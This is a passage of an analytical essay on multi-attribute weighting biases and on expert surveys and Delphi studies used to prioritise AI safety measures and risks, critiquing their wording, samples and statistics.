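In the experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when the range of a criterion changed. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise against asking people to divide 100 points by importance, a method that doesn't make them think about ranges. They recommend swing weighting, but warn that it may not remove the bias completely and suggest checking the results against explicit trade-offs. In the example above, the first set of weights implies that the panel would accept a month's delay in return for five more points of risk reduction. If the members would reject that trade-off, they should change the weights.

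People also tend to give a criterion more weight when an analyst divides it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, and later researchers call it the splitting bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains it as a kind of anchoring, in which people start by giving every item in a group the same weight and then adjust too little.

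This could easily decide the choice between filters and an audit. With equal weights on the three original criteria, the filters win by 73.3 to 56.7. Suppose an analyst replaces risk reduction with four criteria (misuse, accidents, cyberattacks and loss of control), and each measure gets its old risk-reduction score on all four. If the panel weights the six criteria equally, the audit wins by 68.3 to 66.7. A panel can reduce the effect by first dividing the weight between risk reduction, speed and affordability, then dividing the share for risk reduction among its parts.

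Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, question how far the experiments show a bias in individuals. Averages across large groups tend towards equal weights, so an average can show a splitting effect that no individual showed. This is a good objection to the psychological claim, but a panel that averages its members' weights will still use the distorted average.

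A panel can count the same benefit twice if its criteria overlap, even if everyone weights each criterion carefully. For example, a panel might score audits on both risk reduction and public confidence. If the public trusts audits only because they reduce risk, the panel has credited them twice for the same benefit. Overlap is harder to spot when two departments contribute criteria and use different names for the same thing.

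People may also give too much weight to a measure that stands in for what they care about. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call this the proxy bias, and give the example of measuring a power plant's emissions instead of the resulting illness. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it scored filters by the share of harmful requests they block and gave that share as much weight as it would give a reduction in attacks.

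Decision makers often overlook some of their own objectives, so analysts commonly interview several groups and combine their lists of objectives. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider this uncontroversial, since a decision maker can always give an unwanted criterion a weight of zero. Because of the splitting bias, however, the objectives of whichever group writes the most detailed list may get the most weight.

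Finally, someone who already prefers an option can choose criteria that favour it. If an official who favours the audit leaves out speed, and risk reduction keeps twice the weight of affordability, the audit wins by 70 to 63.3. Nobody knows how often this happens. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a broader bias, in which people adjust weights, estimates or the list of options to favour the one they prefer. They do not discuss the choice of criteria separately, and they found only anecdotal evidence for the broader bias, such as skewed risk assessments at the UK's environment department. They think biases of this kind are all hard to correct, and recommend involving people with different values and holding them to account for their judgements.

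### The British ranking of drug harms

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how a panel used the method to compare the harms of drugs. In 2009 the British government's advisory council on drugs chose 16 criteria of harm, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. The following year the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a new body outside government, scored 20 drugs on these criteria in a one-day workshop.

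On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and a score of 0 meant no harm. The experts agreed on the scores in open discussion, without the private estimates that Delphi and IDEA require. Nutt and colleagues regard the discussion as a strength because experts often revised a score after hearing about someone else's experience. But it also gave dominant experts more influence, and the agreed scores do not show whether anyone disagreed.

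The panel then set swing weights. Among the physical harms to users, it judged that indirect deaths, such as those from road accidents or HIV, had the largest swing and that the swing in direct lethality was 80% as large. After all the comparisons, these two criteria received 6.4% and 5.1% of the total weight. Economic cost received the most, at 12.8%, followed by injury to others at 11.5% and crime at 10.2%.

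Alcohol came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Harm to others accounted for 46 of alcohol's 72 points. The ranking had almost no correlation (0.04) with the legal classification of drugs in the UK.

Some of the scores can be compared with outside data. For five drugs, the panel's scores for direct lethality had a correlation of at least 0.98 with death statistics, and its scores for dependence had a correlation of 0.95 with an American survey. Five drugs is a small sample, and the experts presumably knew the statistics already, but the comparisons make it less likely that these scores were badly wrong. Social harms were harder to check, and many criteria had no data.

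The weights have no such check. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge this, so they varied the weights to see when the ranking would change. Crack cocaine would take first place only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46% to nearly 70%. This matches their subtotals, in which alcohol received 26 of the 46 possible points for harm to users and 46 of the 54 for harm to others, while crack received 37 and 17. With those scores, the two drugs tie when harm to users has about 69% of the weight. Small changes in the weights would therefore leave alcohol in first place, but someone who thinks the state should consider only harm to users would put crack, heroin and methamphetamine above it.

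An earlier ranking by Nutt and other colleagues in 2007 averaged scores on nine criteria. Critics objected to the choice of criteria and to the equal weights. The 2010 study addresses the objection to the weights better than the objection to the criteria, since different criteria could still produce a different ranking. A Dutch panel, for instance, based only a quarter of its scores on social harm, while the British panel gave harm to others 54% of the weight. Nutt and colleagues say this difference raised alcohol's position in the British ranking. The two panels' overall results were still similar, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.84.

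A more basic difficulty is that a government cannot choose a policy from the ranking alone. Most of the criteria for harm to others partly reflect how many people use a drug, which the law affects. Alcohol's score therefore describes the harm it causes while it is legal and widely sold, not what would happen if the government restricted it or legalised another drug. Nutt and colleagues say that a better model would separate the harms of drug use from the harms of drug control, and that theirs also leaves out benefits. Similarly, a panel that ranks cyberattacks above fraud has judged which AI risk is worse, but a government choosing between safeguards needs to know how much each one would reduce either risk.

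### Scoring AI policies in 2026

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, do score measures. They look for good packages of measures against three harms that generative AI could cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their formula is a version of the additive model:

F = αM − βC + γD

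Each package of measures is scored on perceived reduction in harm (M), cost (C) and public support (D), with weights α, β and γ. Members of the public had suggested the measures in an earlier study. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for high-scoring packages. It starts with random packages, mixes the best-scoring ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats.

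The three sets of scores came from different sources. For harm, a language model rewrote short stories about a future harm as if the package were in force, and a model then rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. For cost, the four researchers rated each measure from 1 to 3, and any one of them could declare it unworkable. For public support, lay participants said how strongly they agreed with each measure and what priority it should have.

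The weights had a large effect on the results. When only harm reduction counted, the best packages contained 11 measures on average, with a perceived fall in severity of 1.76 points on a five-point scale. With half the weight on harm reduction and a quarter on each of the other two criteria, they contained about five measures, and the perceived fall was still 1.58 points. With equal weights, they contained one or two measures. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the packages included at least one measure that the researchers considered unworkable, such as labelling every AI-generated post on social media.

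Equal weights produce very small packages partly because the formula adds up the costs of the measures in a package but averages their public support. Adding a second, equally popular measure therefore raises the package's cost but not its support. Barnett and colleagues sensibly chose the average so that the formula would not reward including every measure, but averaging also favours short lists.

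Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound. The researchers rescaled each component according to how much it varied among 1,000 random packages, so giving cost and harm reduction the same weight treats a typical difference in cost as mattering as much as a typical difference in harm reduction. A swing-weighting panel would have to consider whether that is true, but here the assumption follows automatically from the choice of packages.

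The harm scores are the weakest part of the method as a guide to what works. Barnett and colleagues tested their rating model against 109 American participants who rated 18 stories, and found correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people the harm affects, so the model can approximate average lay ratings. But people in a larger set of ratings hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A language model also wrote the stories, so if it writes that a fact-checking rule succeeded, the rating will reflect that success. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. They tested the method themselves, without policymakers, and offer it as a way to find options that deserve closer study.

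A different tool, presented in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), scores the text of laws and policies on how much it emphasises safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each area has its own weighted list of topics. Under safety and security, for example, testing has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. The software splits a document into 200-word passages and calculates how close their meaning is to the description of each topic.

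A high score does not mean that a policy would work, and Carvão and colleagues don't claim that it does. Nor does it show whether the policy supports or opposes a measure, because the software cannot distinguish a clause that requires testing from one that exempts a company from it. An official could use the tool to find the passages on testing in a long bill, but would still have to read them.

The researchers interviewed 24 experts, mostly from the United States, found through their own contacts and referrals. The experts could say whether a topic belonged on a list, but found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. This is to be expected from the work on range insensitivity, since it is hard to say whether testing deserves 25% without knowing what a change from the worst to the best testing would involve. The researchers set the final weights themselves, using the interviews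 and an analysis of which topics appear most in policies. How often a topic appears in laws is a poor guide to how much it should matter, and the researchers sometimes departed from it. They gave incident reporting 15%, although the documents contained little about it, because the experts strongly supported it.

Carvão and colleagues tested the tool on 91 policies they had already sorted under the five headings, and the highest score matched the heading for 73 of them. They also ran it on 883 other documents and compared it with six commercial language models, which tended to give most of the points to a single heading. These tests check whether the tool sorts documents consistently, and the results are mixed. The 20 policies filed under safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3).

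One reason is that both headings include cybersecurity. Carvão and colleagues see this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, which is reasonable as long as the five scores stay separate. But if an official added them up to rank bills, a bill on cybersecurity would get credit twice.

Other researchers have begun to replace the panel with AI. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) has one AI system play all the members of a workshop, who agree on criteria, set their own weights and score long-term plans with the additive model. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents write policies that divide 100% among several priorities and then revise them. Their instructions require the final percentages to differ from the previous ones. If new considerations have come up, the agents must usually move at least one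 priority by ten points or more. Some of the movement therefore comes from the instructions, since an agent must change its percentages even if it has no other reason to.

A simulated panel is an inexpensive way to test how sensitive a ranking is to different weights. It is a much weaker basis for deciding which weights are right, because its simulated members bear none of the resulting delay, expense or danger.

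## Single-round surveys of experts on safety measures

Weighting criteria properly takes a panel at least a day, and a Delphi study can take months. It is much quicker to send experts a list of safety measures once and ask what they think of each. Two groups of researchers did this in 2023 and 2024, and in both surveys the experts approved of nearly every measure.

### Fifty practices for AI developers

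In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on what "AGI labs" should do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies that said they aimed to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research.

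The researchers chose people whose publications, positions at relevant organisations or other such signs suggested they knew the field. They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded in April and May 2023. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, and some were counted in more than one group.

Respondents rated 50 statements, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or could answer "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional.

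The average rating was 1.39, and every statement had a positive average. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 answers expressed any disagreement. The five statements with the highest averages called for risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people use a model, and red-teaming by outsiders. Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) supported each of these. Only one statement lacked majority support: 42% agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model.

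In *New Survey*, a summary published a few weeks later, Schuett and colleagues described the support for many of these practices as "overwhelming". They hoped companies would use the results to look for gaps in their own practices, and regulators would use them to set priorities.

### The effect of abstract wording

The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. Respondents answered about 45 statements on average, which leaves roughly 15 seconds for each. An expert can decide in 15 seconds whether an audit sounds sensible, but not how long it should take, who should pay for it or what should happen if the model fails.

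Some of the wording also makes disagreement almost impossible. One statement says that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models. Nobody disagreed, since that would mean opposing restrictions already described as appropriate. Specific restrictions got less support. The average score was 1.80 for the general statement, 1.33 for releasing models in stages, and 1.19 for keeping models on the company's servers and letting customers use them only through an online interface.

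Answers about risk assessments followed the same pattern. No respondent disagreed that labs should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it, but seven of the 51 disagreed that labs should treat a significant update like a new model and repeat the assessment. The second statement makes the workload easier to imagine, because labs update their models often.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but consider this "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. Using a survey to shortlist practices is reasonable, but requiring only majority support would exclude just one of the 50 practices here.

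The researchers also acknowledge that the statements don't say when labs should adopt each practice. Some respondents may have meant immediately, and others in several years or only as AGI approaches. Two people who both strongly agreed with audits could therefore still disagree about whether a company should audit its next model. The survey did not ask for reasons, so there is no way to tell what timing respondents had in mind.

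Respondents could also suggest missing practices, and they added another 50. Only two of these, an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist" clause, came from more than one person. Some of this variety is natural, since the most obvious practices were already on the list, but it still suggests that much of the consensus depended on the researchers having written the statements first.

### Criticism of the sample

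The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the survey in 2025, with a summary by Pacchiardi and Reinstein. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) calls the work insightful and relevant to policy. The reviewer's main concerns are that safety-minded people may be over-represented and that it is hard to tell from agreement in the abstract what would happen in practice. The second reviewer thought it was circular to ask lab employees to endorse statements taken from the labs' own practices.

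Schuett and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They say that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, that those who responded may differ from those who did not, and that future surveys should include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. They argue, however, that 92 people make up a large share of the leading experts in a small field. This is a good defence of the survey as a measure of what specialists in AGI safety think, but a weaker defence of it as a guide to which measures would work, because people who chose this field presumably already believed that the risks were serious when they entered it.

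The labs were unevenly represented too, at least among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Eleven of them listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic, but none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta.

The circularity is harder to answer. Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from what labs already did or planned to do, from proposals in the literature and from discussions with experts. They describe a path in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and governments write them into law. If nearly half the people who judge what counts as best practice work for the companies, regulators may mistake the industry's habits for independent advice.

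### Company employees and other experts

Schuett and colleagues report that lab employees gave higher average ratings (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), and that both differences are statistically significant. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

The detailed results in the same paper do not support this. Averaging the ratings listed for each of the 50 statements gives 1.42 for labs, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia. On the 30 compulsory statements alone, lab employees had the lowest average, at 1.42, compared with 1.45 for civil society and 1.61 for academics. The detailed results cover two fewer academics than the main text, but those two would have needed averages below zero to account for the gap.

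The significance test also has problems. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher value. With 25 lab employees and 13 people from civil society, the count cannot exceed 25 × 13 = 325, but the reported figure is 1,106,715. The test evidently treated each rating as if it came from a different person, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Even then, 50 ratings per person would give at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, so the reported figure is still too high. The claim that lab employees agreed more than other experts therefore deserves little weight.

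Differences on particular statements are more interesting, although none was statistically significant:

| Statement | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
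| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Lab employees seem to have been more comfortable with scrutiny from their peers than with reporting to governments. This would not be surprising, since the rules would apply to them. But with groups this small and 50 statements to compare, some gaps of this size could easily appear by chance.

### Twenty-seven measures against four kinds of risk

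In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each measure would reduce a specific risk. They took four risk categories from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination.

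The researchers approached 303 experts, whom they found through influential papers, recommendations and professional networks. Seventy-six completed the survey, a response rate of 25%. The researchers excluded answers from another 29 who started but didn't finish. About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety, and the rest in one of the four risk areas. Only six people from industry took part, about 12% of those invited, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of the people from nonprofits. The group that would have to carry out the measures therefore had little influence on the results.

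The researchers chose the 27 measures through a literature review and their own judgement. Their criteria included whether a measure could plausibly reduce risk and whether experts had recommended it before. They also tested a list of 37 measures on 15 people at a conference. This process removed most of the unpromising ideas before the main survey began, which is one reason the ratings were high.

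For each measure, respondents said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of the four risks. They had to assume that it was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". The researchers then picked out eight priority measures, which combined high ratings with frequent selection in a separate question about the best ten. For these eight, the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed across the four risk areas were:

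| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59% | 79% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51% | 78% |
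| Input and output filters | 51% | 84% |

How much support for a measure varies with the type of risk may be more useful to a regulator than the level of support for any one type. Support for whistleblower protections hardly varied, while support for filters varied by 33 percentage points. Several experts commented that assessments before deployment would work better for concrete risks, such as those from weapons, than for diffuse ones, such as harm to democracy.

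The instruction to assume good execution probably explains much of the agreement. Respondents wrote that audits could be flawed or biased and that many risks had no standard methods, but they had been instructed to set such problems aside. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the results may overestimate how well the measures would work in practice, and that several participants objected to the large "ifs" involved.

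Some measures also combined several ideas. "Risk-focused governance structures" included board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and a requirement that more than one person approve important decisions. In the trial at the conference, ethics reviews and two-person approval had been among the five lowest-rated measures. The researchers then grouped them with more popular ideas, and the combined measure became one of the eight priorities. A company could therefore cite the survey to support setting up an ethics board, although the only people who had rated ethics reviews separately gave them low ratings.

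### The finding on feasibility

Uuk and colleagues also report that at least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The survey did not ask them to rate feasibility, but they could choose "not feasible" in place of a rating if they thought scientific or technical understanding was not mature enough to carry out a measure robustly. The 91% figure counts everyone who did not choose that option, which could include people who answered "I don't know".

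The measures that experts most often called "not feasible" were identity checks on customers (9%), making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge (8%) and giving a regulator a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe (7%). Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, but they were more doubtful than the percentages suggest. Some questioned whether anyone could forecast a model's abilities well enough to assess its risks before training. Others thought that unlearning was too new and that users might recover the deleted knowledge. Feasibility in the ordinary sense also depends on money, staff and a regulator able to enforce the rules, which these responses don't cover.

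### Agreement without trade-offs

Near-universal agreement suggests that few specialists of this kind object in principle to audits or incident reporting, so an official who proposes them can expect most of the argument to be about details. Agreement was weaker on some measures in the 2023 survey. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a way of managing risk across a whole organisation, and 16% disagreed that labs should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones. Both proposals need more work before anyone makes them compulsory.

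Agreement does not measure the size of an effect. An expert who thinks audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1% and another who thinks they would halve it can both tick "strongly agree". A government also can't use the scores to rank the most popular measures. In the 2023 survey, 47 people strongly agreed with the top-rated practice and 42 with the fifth, so the order depends on whether a few people chose "strongly" or "somewhat".

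Neither survey accounted for cost. Respondents in 2023 could support all 50 practices without giving anything up, but a company with a fixed safety budget has to choose between another month of red-teaming and better protection against theft of the model. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as endorsements, because an expert may believe a measure would reduce a risk and still oppose it.

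Each expert also chose the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce risk most, which came closer to a forced choice. Nearly two thirds included third-party audits. All eight priority measures appeared in more than 40% of the lists, but when everyone picks ten measures out of 27, the average measure appears in 37%. Audits were well above that average, while a measure just over 40% is hardly distinguishable from it. The question also ignored cost, so an expert could choose the ten most expensive measures.

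A more demanding survey could give each measure a price and a delay, then ask experts to spend a fixed budget or choose between packages. Their answers would show what they would give up for an audit, much as swing weighting does. But someone would first have to estimate the prices, and experts who disagreed with the estimates might reject the survey.

The two surveys also corroborate each other less than their similar results suggest, because they are not fully independent. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of their measures, Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers, and at least three people answered both surveys. Panel membership also affects results in ways that go well beyond this overlap.

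### Adoption in company policy and law

Companies had promised several of the popular measures by the time of the second survey. Uuk and colleagues cite voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023 on external red-teaming, sharing information about safety risks and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Commitments made in Seoul in 2024 added safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In 2023, however, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any of the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

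Some measures have since become legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 included whistleblower protections, and so does the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, which also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Governments have been slower to require audits than reporting, although audits were popular in both surveys. None of the governments that Casper and colleagues compared in early 2025 fully required them. Unlike reporting, which leaves the decision to release a model with the company, audits may delay the release.

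## Delphi studies and elicited risk models

The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked each expert once and did not let experts respond to each other's reasons. They also made it hard for experts to say that a measure was good but would never become law. Three groups have since published Delphi studies on AI policy or AI risk, and their results are less uniform than those of the surveys. Other researchers have asked experts to estimate the individual numbers in a model of cyber risk, and some now use language models in place of the experts.

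### RAND's panel on laws and policies

For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts in AI technology and policy over three online rounds in January and February 2025. The experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might encourage behaviour that makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

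The panel considered most categories of measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and its doubts about feasibility had grown by the final round. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

These results may differ from those of the earlier surveys, in which audits were among the most popular measures, because the questions were different. Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should commission audits, and Uuk and colleagues asked whether a legally required audit would reduce risk if everybody carried it out well. RAND's panel also had to consider whether a government could impose one in practice. An expert could answer yes to both earlier questions and still doubt that a government could do this.

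The low ratings could therefore mean that mandatory measures are weak, or only that the experts did not expect them to be adopted. A company has little reason to pay voluntarily for a weak audit. But if audits were rated low because a federal mandate seemed unlikely, a company could still commission one and a state could still require one.

Some evidence suggests that the low ratings reflect expectations about politics. The panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus on promising options that don't need the federal government. According to an unsigned summary that ThinkTankWeekly (2026) published under the report's title, the experts found nearly all the categories desirable but questioned their feasibility in the current political environment. But RAND's own summary, which deserves more weight,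 calls the desirability of most categories uncertain. The low ratings therefore probably reflect doubts about the measures as well as expectations about politics.

ThinkTankWeekly also gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for measures as they affect developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. That order is plausible, since people already planning a crime have less reason to obey another law. But these averages compare groups of people, not individual measures, so they can't be used to separate weak measures from unpopular ones. That would require both effectiveness and feasibility ratings for the same measure, such as mandatory audits.

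The same summary gives the number of experts as 16, which may be the number who finished. If so, a third of the panel dropped out, and some of the growing pessimism could be because the more pessimistic experts stayed. The political situation also changed when a new president took office in January 2025. The experts may have changed their answers because they learned from each other's reasons, moved towards the majority view or reacted to the news.

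So far, events fit the political forecast fairly well. California passed its law on advanced AI later in 2025, while TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes most AI governance as still voluntary or based on general principles. It reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, after reports that one of Anthropic's models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. The panel would have expected the arrangement to be voluntary, but a single cybersecurity scare was enough to prompt a new federal measure. A feasibility rating from early 2025 could go out of date just as quickly. Officials who take a low rating as advice may also help to make it come true by not proposing the measure.

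### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

A policy Delphi is a version of the Delphi method for questions with no single correct answer. Its organisers try to bring out the full range of opinion and treat lasting disagreement as a finding. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one in mid-2024 to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. The study had 29 respondents in all, some of whom took part in only one round.

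For several predictions, the experts rated likelihood and desirability separately, and the two ratings often conflicted. Most experts (86%) considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Four fifths expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, and nobody considered that desirable. Almost half (48%) favoured severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, and 46% thought such restrictions unlikely. A single rating of how "promising" these restrictions are would not distinguish experts who oppose them from those who favour them but think them unlikely.

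The European panel also differed from the American one on voluntary measures. Eighty per cent of its respondents disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One argued that self-regulation had already failed in the UK, where developers had promised early access for testing and not provided it. But the Europeans were judging what the EU should do, while the Americans were partly judging what could happen. The Europeans also had an AI Act to work with, and only one of their second-round respondents came from industry. Neither result shows whether voluntary standards reduce harm.

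When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep European regulation effective as technology changes, 84% of respondents called enforcement resources important. 61% said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology, and 50% of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Uuk and colleagues had told their respondents to assume a competent regulator, but the European experts evidently thought that regulatory competence needed the most attention.

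The Delphi study by Ojanen and colleagues is unusual, and is closer to two linked surveys. The organisers did not show the panel the detailed results of the first round, and they let new people join for the second. Only 12 of the 22 original respondents came back. The design suits the organisers' aim of hearing from more people, but nobody reconsidered an earlier answer after reading a good argument against it.

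### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study from MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three. Except when naming their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of judgements per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

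For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further measures aimed at AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it.

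The judged chance of catastrophe fell substantially in the second scenario. The last column gives each fall as a share of the original figure:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

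"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

The fall from 21.5% to 12% is hard to interpret as an estimate of what safety measures can achieve, because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They deliberately kept the description short, because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, could have anchored respondents on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know.

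The researchers could have asked experts about a specific package, such as outside audits, incident reporting and filters, without giving numbers that might anchor their answers. Instead, one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards and another a licensing system, in which case the average of their answers describes neither. The wording also builds in part of the result, because an expert who is told that the efforts are cost-effective can hardly answer that they achieve nothing. Similarly, nobody in the 2023 survey opposed "appropriate" restrictions. The drop in severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this mainly confirms that experts think sensible efforts would help.

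Comparing the falls is more informative, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to drop, and that their design cannot separate this from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce. Relative falls partly correct for the starting figure. On that measure, the experts were most hopeful about competitive dynamics, perhaps because rules that bind every developer would weaken the race directly. They were less hopeful about power centralisation. One expert argued that the companies developing AI are often those best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures alone cannot easily change.

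Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask their panel which measures would work, what they would cost or whether anyone could carry them out, and they propose another Delphi study to do so. They nevertheless recommend regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements in their conclusion. The panel did assign primary responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, but experts can judge who is responsible for a problem without knowing which measures would solve it. RAND's smaller panel, which did assess policy instruments, was far less confident in the compulsory ones.

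### What the catastrophe figures mean

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and warn against inferring it. The risks are not independent, because an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the largest single figure. If the 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

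The figures are also averages of opinions that differed sharply. Saeri and colleagues report that most experts' expected severity was around the middle level, but they disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe. A minority of very worried experts can therefore raise the average considerably. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far apart the experts were or how wrong they might all be.

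The question format may have raised the lowest estimates. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one nearly empty. Asking directly for the chance of a catastrophe, with options well below 1%, might have produced lower estimates for some of these risks.

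The ranking by severity has a different weakness. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them using each expert's probabilities. If an expert gives a risk probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, from negligible to catastrophic, its score is

(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) / 100 = 3.15

On this scale, a catastrophe counts five thirds as much as substantial harm, even though substantial physical harm is defined as 1 to 99 casualties and catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, a number at least 10,000 times as large. This is why false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, scores 3.44 for severity, while dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance, score 3.49. For anyone mainly worried about disasters, the probabilities are a better guide than the severity ranking.

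Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. The European study reported "high" consensus on severe model restrictions because 82% of respondents chose either "neutral" or "unlikely". Only 41% chose each, so these answers would have failed Saeri and colleagues' 60% requirement.

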